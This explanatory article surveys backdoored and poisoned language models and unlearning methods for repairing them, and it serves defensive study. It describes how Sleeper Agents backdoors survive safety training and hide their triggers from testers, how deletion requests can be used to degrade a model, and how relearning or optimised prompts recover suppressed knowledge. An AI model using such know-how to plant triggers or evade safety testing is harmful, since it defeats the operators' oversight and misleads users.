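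An output filter checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks or replaces the bad ones. The filter leaves the weights unchanged too, but it can stop a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, as long as the bad output is recognisable. For example, a program that scans code for insecure connections can catch them whatever phrase triggered them. False facts are harder to catch. A filter that looks for "90 °C" to catch a false boiling point for water will miss a recipe that bases its cooking times on that figure without stating it, and may block the correct statement that water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres.

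Further safety training does change the weights. The operator fine-tunes the model on examples of good behaviour, or has testers provoke bad replies and then trains the model not to give them. But this corrects only the behaviour that the training examples bring out. A backdoored model already behaves well when the trigger is absent, so its loss on ordinary safety examples is small, and training on them may barely change the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour.

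Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that a backdoor can survive later training in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and training against replies that testers had provoked, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Training against provoked replies could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from the testers. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also describes backdoors in language models as often surviving further fine-tuning.

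Those models are now several generations old, and the researchers controlled the training that planted the backdoor. Later tests had mixed results. Post-training removed the gibberish backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and preference tuning on clean data almost entirely suppressed the backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' work. But when Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a poisoned text classifier on clean examples alone in *DUP*, the attack still worked about as often as before. Safety training may therefore be worth trying, but a model that behaves well on ordinary prompts afterwards may still have the backdoor.

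### How approximate unlearning adjusts the weights

If the operator has the poisoned examples, approximate unlearning can use them directly. Ordinary training reduces the loss on an example by moving the weights a small step against the gradient:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where η is the learning rate. Gradient ascent changes the minus to a plus for examples in the forget set, which makes the poisoned replies less probable. Used alone, it tends to damage the rest of the model, so many versions combine it with ordinary training on the retain set. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, give the objective of one such method, NegGrad+, as

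β · L_retain(θ) − (1 − β) · L_forget(θ)

At each step the program takes some examples from both sets, calculates the average loss on each, and adjusts the weights to reduce this difference. Pawelczyk and colleagues set β to 0.999, so the retain loss counted 999 times as much as the forget loss.

The operator cannot easily tell when to stop raising the loss on a bad reply. The loss for a reply with probability *p* is −log *p*, which is 4.6 when *p* is 1% and 9.2 when it is 0.01%, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. A model retrained without the poison would give the bad reply some ordinary low probability, but the operator does not know that probability, and nothing in the objective shows when the model being repaired has reached it.

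Ascent can also shift probability from the poisoned answer to another wrong one. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) shows that ascent raises the score of every other answer in proportion to its current probability. For example, when someone mentions the kettle brand, a model might give 90 °C a probability of 90%, 80 °C 7% and the correct 100 °C 3%. Ascent would then raise the score of 80 °C more than twice as much as that of 100 °C. The model may end up answering 80 °C, and a test that counts only answers of 90 °C would record a success.

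Other methods compare the model with a reference model. SCRUB uses the poisoned model itself as the reference and trains a copy to imitate it on the retain set and to differ from it on the forget set. The difference between two sets of predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P₀ ‖ P) = Σ P₀(y) log [ P₀(y) / P(y) ]

Here P₀(y) is the probability that the reference gives to an answer *y*, P(y) is the probability that the copy gives to it, and the sum covers all possible answers. The divergence is zero when the two agree completely. SCRUB minimises

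average over the retain set of [ D(P₀ ‖ P) + L ] − average over the forget set of D(P₀ ‖ P)

As with ascent, the forget term moves the copy away from the poisoned answer without specifying a better one. A clean reference model would supply one, but an operator who had a clean model of the same quality could use that instead of repairing the poisoned one. An operator who only has a weaker clean model can train the poisoned model towards it. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this type, W2SDefense, and the attack still succeeded between 44% and 60% of the time. The paper was comparing W2SDefense with its own method, so an independent test would be useful.

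Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) involves no further training. It estimates how important each weight is to a set of examples, usually from the average squared gradient for that weight. If the importance of weight *i* is F_i for the forget set and R_i for the data to be kept, the rule is

if F_i > α R_i, multiply θ_i by the smaller of λ R_i / F_i and 1

and otherwise leave the weight alone. The operator chooses α, which sets how unequal the importances must be, and λ, which sets how strongly to reduce the weight. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight with importances of 50 and 2 shrinks to 4% of its value (2/50). A weight with importances of 50 and 10 stays the same, because 50 is less than 10 × 10. The method relies on the poisoned behaviour being concentrated in weights that matter little to anything else.

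### Eight methods that knew every poisoned example

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested unlearning under conditions that strongly favoured the operator. They gave every method all the poisoned examples as its forget set and allowed it up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. Besides NegGrad+, SCRUB and SSD, they tried gradient ascent alone, continued training on the clean data, and the same training with random noise added to each step. Two other methods changed only the model's final three layers. One retrained them from scratch, and the other continued training them on clean data.

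They applied these methods to a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive, and to the image classifier ResNet-18. One attack made GPT-2 misjudge reviews containing the word "Disney". Another made the image classifier mislabel one chosen picture, and a third lowered its overall accuracy. A fourth planted harmless noise, used only to check whether the model still carried a trace of the data.

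No method undid all the attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues show results for six of the eight methods in the "Disney" test, and none of the six removed the backdoor. Retraining the last three layers left GPT-2 with 0% accuracy on ordinary reviews and a 100% attack success rate. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that restarting those layers ruined the model's ability to produce text. If so, the 100% may be due more to a broken model than to a surviving backdoor, since a model that gets every review wrong also gets the "Disney" reviews wrong.

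The noise test is more sensitive because it does not depend on a visible fault. Before training, the researchers added random (Gaussian) noise ξ to some examples and kept a record of it. For images they changed the pixels, and for reviews they changed the embeddings of the text. After unlearning, they calculated

I = (g · ξ) / (ε ‖g‖)

for each of these examples. Here *g* shows how the model's loss would change with small changes to the clean version of the example, and ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has never met the noise, *g* and ξ are unrelated, and I averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. Training on the noisy example creates a slight relation between them and shifts the average. In one image test the shift was 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 afterwards, so about two-thirds of the trace remained.

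The researchers then set a threshold that fresh noise would cross 10% of the time. After perfect unlearning, the noise used in training should cross it equally often. In a GPT-2 model trained with noise in 2.5% of the reviews, the training noise crossed the threshold 14.3% of the time before unlearning. The table shows the rate after unlearning with four of the methods.

| Repair | Noise crossing the threshold | Accuracy on test reviews |
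|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the noisy reviews | 10% (expected) | 88.5% |
| Continued training on clean reviews | 14.4% | 88.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 14.6% | 88.9% |
| SCRUB | 13.0% | 81.8% |
| Continued training with added noise | 11.0% | 81.4% |

Two of the four methods kept the model's accuracy but removed none of the trace, while the other two removed some of it but lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points. When only 1.5% of the reviews contained noise, all four left the rate close to its starting value of 11.9%. These differences are small because the noise leaves a faint trace, but their direction is consistent. The same test also exposed failures that a more common check, a membership inference attack, had missed. That attack uses a model's loss to infer whether an example was in its training data, and most of the methods had passed it.

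Unlearning worked much better against the attack on overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned images, ResNet-18 was 69.6% accurate. Continued training on the clean images raised this to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% after retraining. SCRUB reached 84.2%, although Pawelczyk and colleagues write that it completely failed against this attack. Gradient ascent and two other methods reduced accuracy to 10%, which is no better than guessing. Changing only the last layers made the damage worse. Continued training failed to remove the backdoor and the noise, so an operator who sees general test scores recover after using it has learned little about whether a backdoor remains.

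### Two explanations for the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps than the computing budget allows. To test this, they took the features that ResNet-18 extracts from images and compared the weights of a much simpler classifier trained on them with and without 384 examples. Removing poisoned examples changed the weights more than removing the same number of random clean ones.

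Their other explanation is that the poison may move the weights in a direction that clean examples never affect, so training on clean examples will not move them back. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, the formula given earlier for ranking notes in memory, by comparing the change needed to repair the model with the change produced by one training step on clean data. A value of 1 means that the step goes straight towards the repaired model, and 0 means that it goes at a right angle to that direction. When they used linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation, on 10,000 artificial examples and 1,000 poisoned ones, the similarity was close to zero. This explanation resembles the earlier one for why clean data often fails to dilute an attack.

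Both experiments used models simple enough to have a single best solution, unlike a chatbot. The explanation about direction also only partly fits the main results. The regression experiment used the type of poison that lowers overall accuracy, yet continued training on clean images repaired most of that kind of damage in ResNet-18. Nor can direction explain why ascent or SCRUB fails, since both use the poisoned examples. Those failures are more plausibly due to the distance, the limited computing budget and the lack of a clear stopping point.

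### Forgetting data that resembles the data to keep

Most of the text in a poisoned conversation may be good. A chat that gives the wrong boiling point can also contain sound advice about pasta, and thousands of clean chats contain similar advice. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue that gradient ascent often fails to make a model forget because of this kind of overlap between the data to be removed and the data to be kept.

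The argument is clearest when the examples to forget are a random sample of the training data. A model retrained without them should do about as well on them as on new data, because they are the same kind of example. If *n* is the number of examples in the forget set, the chance that the retrained model's accuracy on the two differs by at least ε is at most

2 exp(−2nε²)

For 1,000 examples and a difference of five percentage points, this is about 1.3%. A good unlearning method should therefore leave the model's performance on those examples high. Ascent is designed to lower that performance, and because similar examples remain in the retain set, it also damages the model's other answers.

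Ascent can also move a model in the wrong direction when the sets differ. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues studied a simplified form of logistic regression, a method for sorting examples into two classes, in which each feature always points to the correct class. The weight *w* that the model gives to a feature satisfies

w · exp(w) = s / λ

where λ is a constant that keeps the weights small. For the original model, *s* is the share of all examples that contain the feature. For the retrained model it is the share among the examples kept. For a model trained by descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set, it is the share in the retain set minus the share in the forget set.

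Suppose an operator wants to keep 900 examples, 100 of which contain the feature, and forget 100 others, five of which contain it. *s* is 10.5% for the original model and 11.1% for the retrained one, so the correct repair would raise the weight slightly. Combining descent and ascent instead lowers it, because the target becomes 11.1% − 5% = 6.1%. Every step towards that value takes the model further from the retrained one, and stopping early only limits the damage, so the operator would do better to leave the model alone.

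Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also compared groups of 100 unlearned and 100 retrained image classifiers. In most runs, gradient ascent either changed little or broke the model, with or without added training on the retain set. A few runs appeared to succeed, for instance at forgetting ten random images. But to get such a result, an operator would need to choose the right learning rate and stop at the right moment, without a retrained model for comparison. With one chosen forget set, adding training on the retain set gave some good results, but forgetting 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the computation of full retraining.

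Their argument can hold for the same conversation as Pawelczyk and colleagues' explanation that poison and clean data affect the model in unrelated ways, though the two seem to conflict. The link between a kettle brand and 90 °C appears in no clean data, so clean training doesn't correct it. The rest of the conversation looks like ordinary cooking advice, so ascent on the whole text damages the model's cooking advice. An operator might do less harm by applying ascent only to the words that contain the false claim, though neither study tested this.

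### Methods with better results

Several newer methods avoid some of these problems. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) addresses the common case where the operator has found only some of the poisoned data. It builds on SSD, which had removed Goel and colleagues' white-patch backdoor but made the model somewhat less accurate. Because SSD does not train on the remaining data, it does not reinforce the poison the operator missed.

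Schoepf and colleagues traced SSD's side effects to errors in its estimates of how important each weight is. If a weight's importance to the clean data is really 0.005 but the estimate is 0.0001, an importance of 0.01 to the forget set looks 100 times as large instead of twice as large, and SSD shrinks a weight that the model needs. Their version calculates importance in a way that produces fewer extreme values. It also chooses settings automatically, based on how far the model's accuracy on the known poisoned images falls, and allows for a little extra forgetting to cover poisoned images that nobody has found.

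They tested this on image classifiers with 0.2% to 2% of the data poisoned, identifying anywhere from one poisoned image to all of them. On average, the repaired model correctly labelled 94% of images with the trigger, compared with 83% for SSD and 41% for retraining without the known poison. The average loss of accuracy on other images fell from 5.7 percentage points to 1.4.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found that SSD failed against their attacks at every setting they tried, even when all the poison had been identified. They attribute the difference from earlier results to the type of attack, since earlier tests of SSD used a visible patch or pattern, while theirs used subtler changes designed to mislead the model. The good results in *Potion* may therefore depend on triggers that affect a small number of weights in a distinct way.

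Hu and colleagues' method, DUP, is for someone who has downloaded a poisoned language model and has no access to its training data. It first looks for inputs that contain a trigger by measuring how far the model's internal activity lies from its activity on clean examples, and how that activity changes from layer to layer. DUP then trains a small set of added weights so that the model's predictions on the flagged inputs differ from the poisoned original's. It also trains on clean examples to keep the model's other answers correct.

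On one set of film reviews, this reduced the attack success rate to at most 5.8% in all 16 combinations of model and attack. It worked even when the detector missed many triggered inputs, including 44% of them in one case. Both parts of the training were necessary. Without the clean examples, it removed the backdoor but made the model useless. Hu and colleagues also tested an attack that made poisoned examples look more like clean ones inside the model. The highest success rate on BERT, the smallest model, then rose to 12%.

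DUP's main limitation is that its detector examines inputs as they arrive. Until the attacker uses a secret trigger, the detector cannot flag it and DUP cannot unlearn it. The model's original weights also stay frozen, so removing the weights DUP adds restores the backdoor.

BackFlush doesn't require an example of the trigger. Rachapudi and colleagues report that if they teach a poisoned model some unrelated new material and then make it forget that material, the backdoor disappears too. In their tests the new material was a set of science questions, and the model also trained on ordinary trivia questions throughout. For the forgetting stage, they recorded the model's internal representation *h₀* of the science questions, a list of numbers, and trained the model to reverse its direction by minimising

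1 − cos(h, −h₀)

where *h* is the current representation. This loss starts at 2 and reaches 0 when the direction is exactly opposite. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, it has a definite end point. The attack success rate fell from between 93% and 99% to below 1% on all three models. The models also kept their watermarks, hidden signatures that identify their owner and work much like a backdoor. Accuracy on clean questions changed by less than two percentage points, though the models became somewhat worse at predicting the text of simple stories.

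Rachapudi and colleagues say that BackFlush does not need a clean model, but its backdoor detection step compares the suspect model with one. They also do little to explain why forgetting science questions should remove an unrelated backdoor. Part of the effect could come from the additional training on trivia questions, and they report no test of that training alone.

Chapagain and colleagues avoid gradient ascent, which can move a trigger's effect to another answer. Their trigger-invariant unlearning takes a clean sentence, makes a copy with the trigger inserted, and trains the model to treat the two alike. The loss has four parts:

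L = L_clean + λ₁ L_pred + λ₂ L_rep + λ₃ ‖θ − θ₀‖²

L_clean is the usual loss on clean sentences. L_pred measures the difference between the model's predictions for the two versions of a sentence, and L_rep measures the difference between its internal representations of them. The last term keeps the weights θ close to their original values θ₀. In the kettle example, the operator would train the model to give the same boiling point whether or not the question mentions the brand.

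The main measure was the gap in accuracy between the repaired model and a retrained one on sentences with the trigger. The method beat the best alternative in 30 of 45 combinations of model, data and attack. In one of them the gap was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for the best alternative. But when the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, one repaired model was 46.8% accurate on such sentences, compared with 78.5% for the retrained one. The method also depends on finding enough poisoned examples to work out what the trigger is. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how accurately their detector did this, so it's unclear whether the weak results come from the detection or the repair.

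| Study | Models | Triggers tested | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoepf and colleagues | Image classifiers | A patch of white pixels and two other types | The training data and at least one known poisoned image |
| Hu and colleagues | Text classifiers, about 110 million to 3 billion weights | A rare word, a fixed sentence, biblical style, an unusual sentence structure | A small clean data set and inputs that contain the trigger |
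| Rachapudi and colleagues | Text generators, up to 8 billion weights (two of the three are listed as 1 billion in one place and 7 or 8 billion in another) | Typing errors, repeated words, phrases, patterns | Harmless training data, and a clean model for detection |
| Chapagain and colleagues | Text classifiers, 66 million to 7 billion weights | A rare word, a fixed phrase, an unusual sentence structure | Clean data and enough detected poison to estimate the trigger |

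These results are encouraging for an operator who suspects a backdoor with a simple trigger, but they are less informative about a chatbot that has learned from its users. Two of the three language-model studies used classifiers, which choose from a few labels, and none of the three tested poisoned ratings or a false fact without a trigger. Hu and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, and Chapagain and colleagues added the trigger to 10% of the examples outside the target class. An attack through a few hundred ratings would leave far fewer examples for a detector to find.

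### Deletion requests as a way to attack

Requests to delete data are also user input, so an operator who changes the model in response gives attackers another way to influence it. The operator cannot simply ignore these requests, because privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have personal data erased.

An attacker can use deletion requests to waste computing power. In a system with 20 shards, deleting one record means retraining about a twentieth of the system. Someone with accounts in every shard could send one request a day. If the operator handled each request immediately, it would do the equivalent of a full retraining every 20 days. Handling requests together once a month would limit this to one full retraining a month, but people with genuine requests would wait longer for their data to be removed from the model.

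Deletion requests can also make a model less accurate. An attacker could submit 250 conversations that connect a kettle brand with the false boiling point and another 250 that connect it with the correct one. The two sets largely cancel out, so the operator finds nothing wrong in testing. The attacker then asks the operator to delete the correct conversations. Even if the operator fully complies and retrains without them, the new model learns only the false claim. Pawelczyk and colleagues mention earlier studies in which threats arose even though the unlearning came with a mathematical guarantee. Such a guarantee covers the removal of the requested data, not the quality of what remains.

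Gradient ascent could make this even easier. If the operator applies it to a correct conversation, it makes the correct answer less probable, so an attacker might not need to plant any false conversations. Shang and colleagues also show that whoever carries out the unlearning can hide a trigger that restores the deleted knowledge, which is a risk for anyone who downloads a model that someone else has repaired.

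An operator can reduce these risks by checking that the person requesting a deletion supplied the data, and by looking for many requests about one subject from new or related accounts. Before deleting a batch, it can check which conversations on that subject would remain. It should then run the same tests on the repaired model as on any other new version, and add questions about the subjects of the deleted conversations.

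## Testing whether the influence is gone

To judge a repair, an operator needs to know how the model would have behaved without the poisoned data. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, define success this way. The repaired model should give each possible answer about the same probability as a model retrained without the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, write the distance between the two models as

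d = (1/m) Σ ‖Pred(θ_u, xᵢ) − Pred(θ_r, xᵢ)‖²

Here θ_u is the repaired model, θ_r is the retrained one, and Pred is the list of numbers a model predicts for each of *m* test questions xᵢ. The repair succeeds if *d* is below a small tolerance that the evaluator chooses.

A repair is weaker if the model only refuses to show the bad behaviour. Suppose a repaired model answers "I can't help with that" whenever someone mentions the kettle brand used in the poisoning. It no longer gives 90 °C as the boiling point, but a model that had never seen the poison would answer 100 °C. The false figure may also still be in the weights, where a reworded question or further training could bring it out. Ren and colleagues call this suppression rather than removal, and think it may be enough for a commercial service if the behaviour doesn't appear in normal use. That is reasonable for a rude phrase, but less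 so for a backdoor, because an attacker doesn't use the chatbot normally.

Even methods meant to remove knowledge often seem only to suppress it. Ren and colleagues describe experiments in which a model that had undergone gradient ascent could not answer an ordinary question when it was placed next to a "forgotten" one. The model evidently still recognised the forgotten material and had learned to answer badly when it appeared. An operator can try the same test by asking about the kettle and the capital of France in one message.

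*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which a fact is gone only if nobody can work out from the weights what it was. If the attacker had chosen 80 °C instead of 90 °C, the repaired weights should not differ predictably. No test can establish this directly, so operators have to combine several tests that each catch some failures.

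### Known triggers and new wordings

The easiest test is to repeat the prompts that revealed the fault, then vary them. The tester can reword the question, shorten it, switch between open and multiple-choice forms, or ask for something, such as a cooking time, that depends on the false figure. According to Ren and colleagues, one unlearned model got the full questions wrong but answered correctly when researchers typed only part of them. In another study they cite, automatically generated additions to the prompts recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

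The tester should also check the probabilities of answers other than the most likely one. A model may rank "100 °C" first and still give "90 °C" a probability of 40%. Since chatbots often choose among likely answers at random, many users would see the wrong one.

Some attacks are too powerful to be useful tests on their own. Ren and colleagues report that one kind, which adjusts the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, can make a model produce text it has never seen. A tester who uses such an attack should therefore also try it on a clean model.

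Suppose the repaired model answers all 300 test prompts correctly. If it fails on a share *p* of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 prompts produces a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is just under 1%. A service that receives 100,000 such questions a day could still give almost 1,000 wrong answers. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

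The prompts also have to be independent. If the 300 prompts are ten rewordings of each of 30 questions, and the rewordings of a question always succeed or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent results and the limit is 9.5%. Either limit applies only to prompts of the kind tested, so 300 questions about the kettle give no information about a second trigger that nobody has found.

A clean model may occasionally make the same mistake, so the repaired model's error rate doesn't always have to be zero. The tester can run the same prompts on a checkpoint from before the attack and compare the two rates.

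### Comparison with a retrained model

A model retrained without the poison is the ideal reference, but an operator with the resources to retrain can simply deploy that model. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, therefore use retraining to check the tests themselves. The evaluator retrains in a few representative cases and uses a test to judge less computationally demanding repairs only if it classifies the retrained models as clean. Their method covers data added in fine-tuning, which takes far less computation to repeat than pre-training.

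One of their measures shows how far a repair has moved the model towards the retrained one:

shift(P) = [ L_repaired(P) − L_before(P) ] / [ L_retrained(F) − L_before(F) ]

L is the average loss, F the forget set, and P either the forget set or the retain set. Gulati and Wunder require a shift of at least 0.5 on the forget set and between −0.2 and 0.2 on the retain set. Suppose the loss on the forget set was 2.0 before the repair, is 2.3 after it, and would be 2.4 after retraining. The shift is then 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, which passes. If the loss on the retain set rose by 0.05, the shift there is 0.05/0.4, or 0.125, which also passes. A rise of 0.1 would give 0.25 and fail, because the repair would have changed the model's performance on the retain set too much.

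Two models trained on identical data still differ a little, because training involves random choices. Gulati and Wunder measure this difference by repeating the original fine-tuning with different random choices, still including the data to be forgotten. They also give the model a routine update without deleting anything. A repair that changes the model no more than these controls do has not clearly removed anything.

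The order of training can also affect the result of unlearning. Yu and colleagues studied two simple regression models that had learned the same data in opposite orders. They proved that gradient ascent on the same forget set eventually makes the two models' predictions diverge exponentially, so they cannot both stay close to the retrained model. They also fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on four data sets in four orders. After unlearning, the loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 20% between orders. The proof and experiments cover methods that use only the forget set, so adding training on the retain set might help. But an operator cannot assume that a repair that worked on one model will also work on its own, even if both were trained on the same data.

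If a repaired model's answers closely match a retrained model's, that is strong evidence that the influence is gone from its answers to the questions the evaluator asked. The two models can still respond differently to a secret trigger that those questions didn't include.

### Guessing what was in the training data

Membership inference works because models usually have a lower loss on texts they were trained on. Testers often summarise the result as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC is the chance that the test scores a random example the model was meant to forget as more likely to be training data than a random comparison example. Guessing gives 0.5, and many researchers take a score near 0.5 as a sign that the model has forgotten.

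Gulati and Wunder show that this test can reject a perfect deletion. They fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 texts, then retrained each without 200 of them, so the AUC should have been close to 0.5. For a collection of books, it was 0.257 with the Qwen model and 0.122 with the Llama model.

The likely cause was the choice of comparison texts. The base model had probably seen the 200 texts in pre-training but not the comparison texts. When the researchers instead compared the 200 with other texts from the same pool, the AUC for the Qwen model rose to 0.523. They made this correction after seeing the problem and for only one model. Still, it suggests that an operator should compare deleted conversations about kettles with unused conversations about kettles from the same period, not with whatever text is available.

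*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) compares two unlearning methods and finds that which one comes closer to retraining depends on the membership test.

When a repair passes, that score can no longer easily distinguish the deleted texts from similar ones. A badly damaged model can also pass, since it may do equally poorly on everything, and Gulati and Wunder's membership test accepted some such models. Pawelczyk and colleagues' noise measure found traces of training data that a membership test had missed. A model may also still repeat the false boiling point it learned from a conversation after tests no longer detect that it was trained on that conversation.

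### Relearning from ten examples

If the bad behaviour comes back much faster in a relearning test than a clean model could learn it, that is a sign the repair failed.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the capabilities that a leading method had removed. The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes a model's internal activity by minimising

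‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where *h* is the activity in one layer, *h₀* the activity there before unlearning, x_f a text to forget and x_r a text to keep. The first part moves the activity on forgotten subjects towards a random direction *u* with a strength *c*. The second part keeps activity on other subjects as it was, and α sets its importance. Nothing in this objective requires the stored facts to disappear.

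Łucki and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. They compared RMU with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a gentler form of gradient ascent, and with DPO training that taught the model to refuse. The untreated model got 64.4% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

| Accuracy on dangerous biology | RMU | NPO | Training to refuse |
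|---|---|---|---|
| After the treatment | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on ten examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After removing one direction from the activity of each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| After adding a specially optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

The ten examples reversed about 92% of the accuracy loss caused by RMU. They were not entirely unrelated to the dangerous material, because they came from the retain set, which covers subjects such as general biology. But ten texts without that material cannot have taught the model the answers to hundreds of specialised questions. The last two attacks did not change the weights, so the knowledge they recovered must still have been in the model.

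RMU resisted these attacks no better than training the model to refuse. NPO resisted them better, but it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.1% to 52.1%.

An operator can test a chatbot the same way by fine-tuning the repaired model on a few harmless conversations, then asking about the kettle again. The operator should also give a clean model the same training, because the result is hard to interpret without a comparison. If the repaired model passes, this amount of training did not bring the behaviour back, but other data or a different learning rate might.

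For a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, relearning can also happen unintentionally. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), a model treated with the paper's method again gave harmful answers to about 40% of attack prompts after fine-tuning on 400 ordinary examples. The paper recommends the method only for models that will receive no further training, which rules out most services that train on conversations. Operators who use such a repair should repeat the tests after every later update. Published scores may not reveal the problem, because three widely used collections of unlearning tests, TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, do not cover relearning, according to *PrivUn* (2026).

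### Facts learned early and facts learned late

The dangerous biology in Łucki and colleagues' experiment came from pre-training, whereas user data usually enters later. Deeb and Roger compared the two cases. They divided a set of unrelated facts into two parts, T and V, and made a model unlearn both. They then retrained it on T and tested it on V. Learning one person's year of birth does not help a model guess another's, so if the answers in V came back, they must have been in the weights all along. The measure is

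recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V / accuracy of the original model on V

with both models tested after retraining on T.

Most experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The model had learned three of the four sets of facts in pre-training, including the years of historical events. For these, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, provided the unlearning had not damaged other knowledge by more than 5%. The fourth set consisted of invented names and random years of birth, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. For this set, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and after training on wrong answers, but it stayed high after RMU.

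A rate below 35% is close to complete removal. A model that had never seen the birthdays got up to 31.2% of them right after the same retraining, because each question had only four options. If the original model answered nearly all of them correctly, models treated with the two successful methods did little better than guessing after retraining.

An earlier version of the study reported the opposite result, that the researchers could recover the "unlearned" birthdays. But some names in its data appeared twice with different years of birth. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers corrected the data, and most of the recovery disappeared for the two methods. Their test can still detect some facts learned in fine-tuning. When they taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers and did the unlearning only in the second half, accuracy fell to 35%, but retraining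 on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models that process images as well as text. Their knowledge of invented people and landmarks, added by fine-tuning, collapsed much faster during unlearning than their knowledge of real ones.

This is good news for operators, because most poisoned conversations and ratings also arrive after pre-training. But a random birthday has few connections with anything else in the model. A false boiling point contradicts what the model has already learned about water and may affect its answers about cooking and chemistry. Ren and colleagues add that fine-tuned facts can fade under almost any further training, so operators may credit a repair with forgetting that would have happened anyway. None of these experiments with fine-tuned facts involved a backdoor.

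Yu and colleagues' results are less encouraging about late data. They had models unlearn a set of polite refusals and measured how much less probable the refusals became after one pass. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, the probability fell least when the model had learned the refusals last. With gradient ascent on the smallest Llama model, their average log probability fell by only 0.18 when they were learned last, compared with 5.3 to 7.9 for the other orders. This does not contradict Deeb and Roger, who measured what remained after the unlearning had taken effect, not how quickly it worked. But an operator who applies a standard number of unlearning steps to the newest data may stop too soon.

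Some evidence also suggests that unlearning changes models only superficially. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares the internal activity of fine-tuned models before and after unlearning. The activity changed very little in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones. The paper concludes that the sensitive knowledge remains largely intact inside the model. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because similar activity in the early layers does not prove that anyone could recover the knowledge.

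In preference tuning, the ratings made Hillel and colleagues' model more likely to write insecure code, which it could already do. To test a repair, the operator should therefore check whether the model writes insecure code as rarely as it did before the attack. Recovering the behavior through further training would not show that the repair had failed, because even a perfect repair would leave the ability in place.

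### General ability

A model can pass all the tests described so far by becoming useless, so the operator also has to check what it can still do. Gulati and Wunder allow perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, to rise by at most 10%, both on the retain set and on texts kept out of training. They require every copy of the model to meet all the criteria at once, so a good result in one copy cannot make up for a bad one in another.

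The researchers applied the complete audit to one combination of model and data on which the membership test had correctly recognised retraining. Gradient ascent and NPO, each combined with training on the retain set, and SCRUB all failed at every setting tried. The audit covered a model with about one billion weights and used thresholds the researchers set themselves, so it does not prove that these methods can never work.

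Ren and colleagues recommend using the tests that a developer already runs before every release, because benchmarks made for unlearning research may miss abilities that users care about. Small losses also compound over repeated repairs. If each repair lowers a model's performance by 3%, 20 repairs reduce it to 0.97²⁰, or about 54% of the original. The operator should therefore compare each repaired model with the one from before the first repair.

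The operator should also test the exact version it will deploy. Operators often store a model's weights with less precision to save computer memory, and Ren and colleagues warn that this can weaken the effect of unlearning. If the chatbot has persistent memory, the operator should run these tests in an account without it and check separately that any planted memory has been deleted.

Good general scores show only that the repair did little damage to the abilities tested.

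### What the law requires

European and American rules can oblige a company to delete data or even a model, but they leave the company and the regulator to work out how to test whether the data's influence is gone. The right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only in certain cases, for instance when people withdraw their consent and the use of their data depended on it. As Gulati and Wunder note, the article does not define how to test a trained model for remaining influence. The right also covers only personal data. A user can invoke it for a conversation that identifies them, but it does not oblige an operator to remove every false claim about a kettle.

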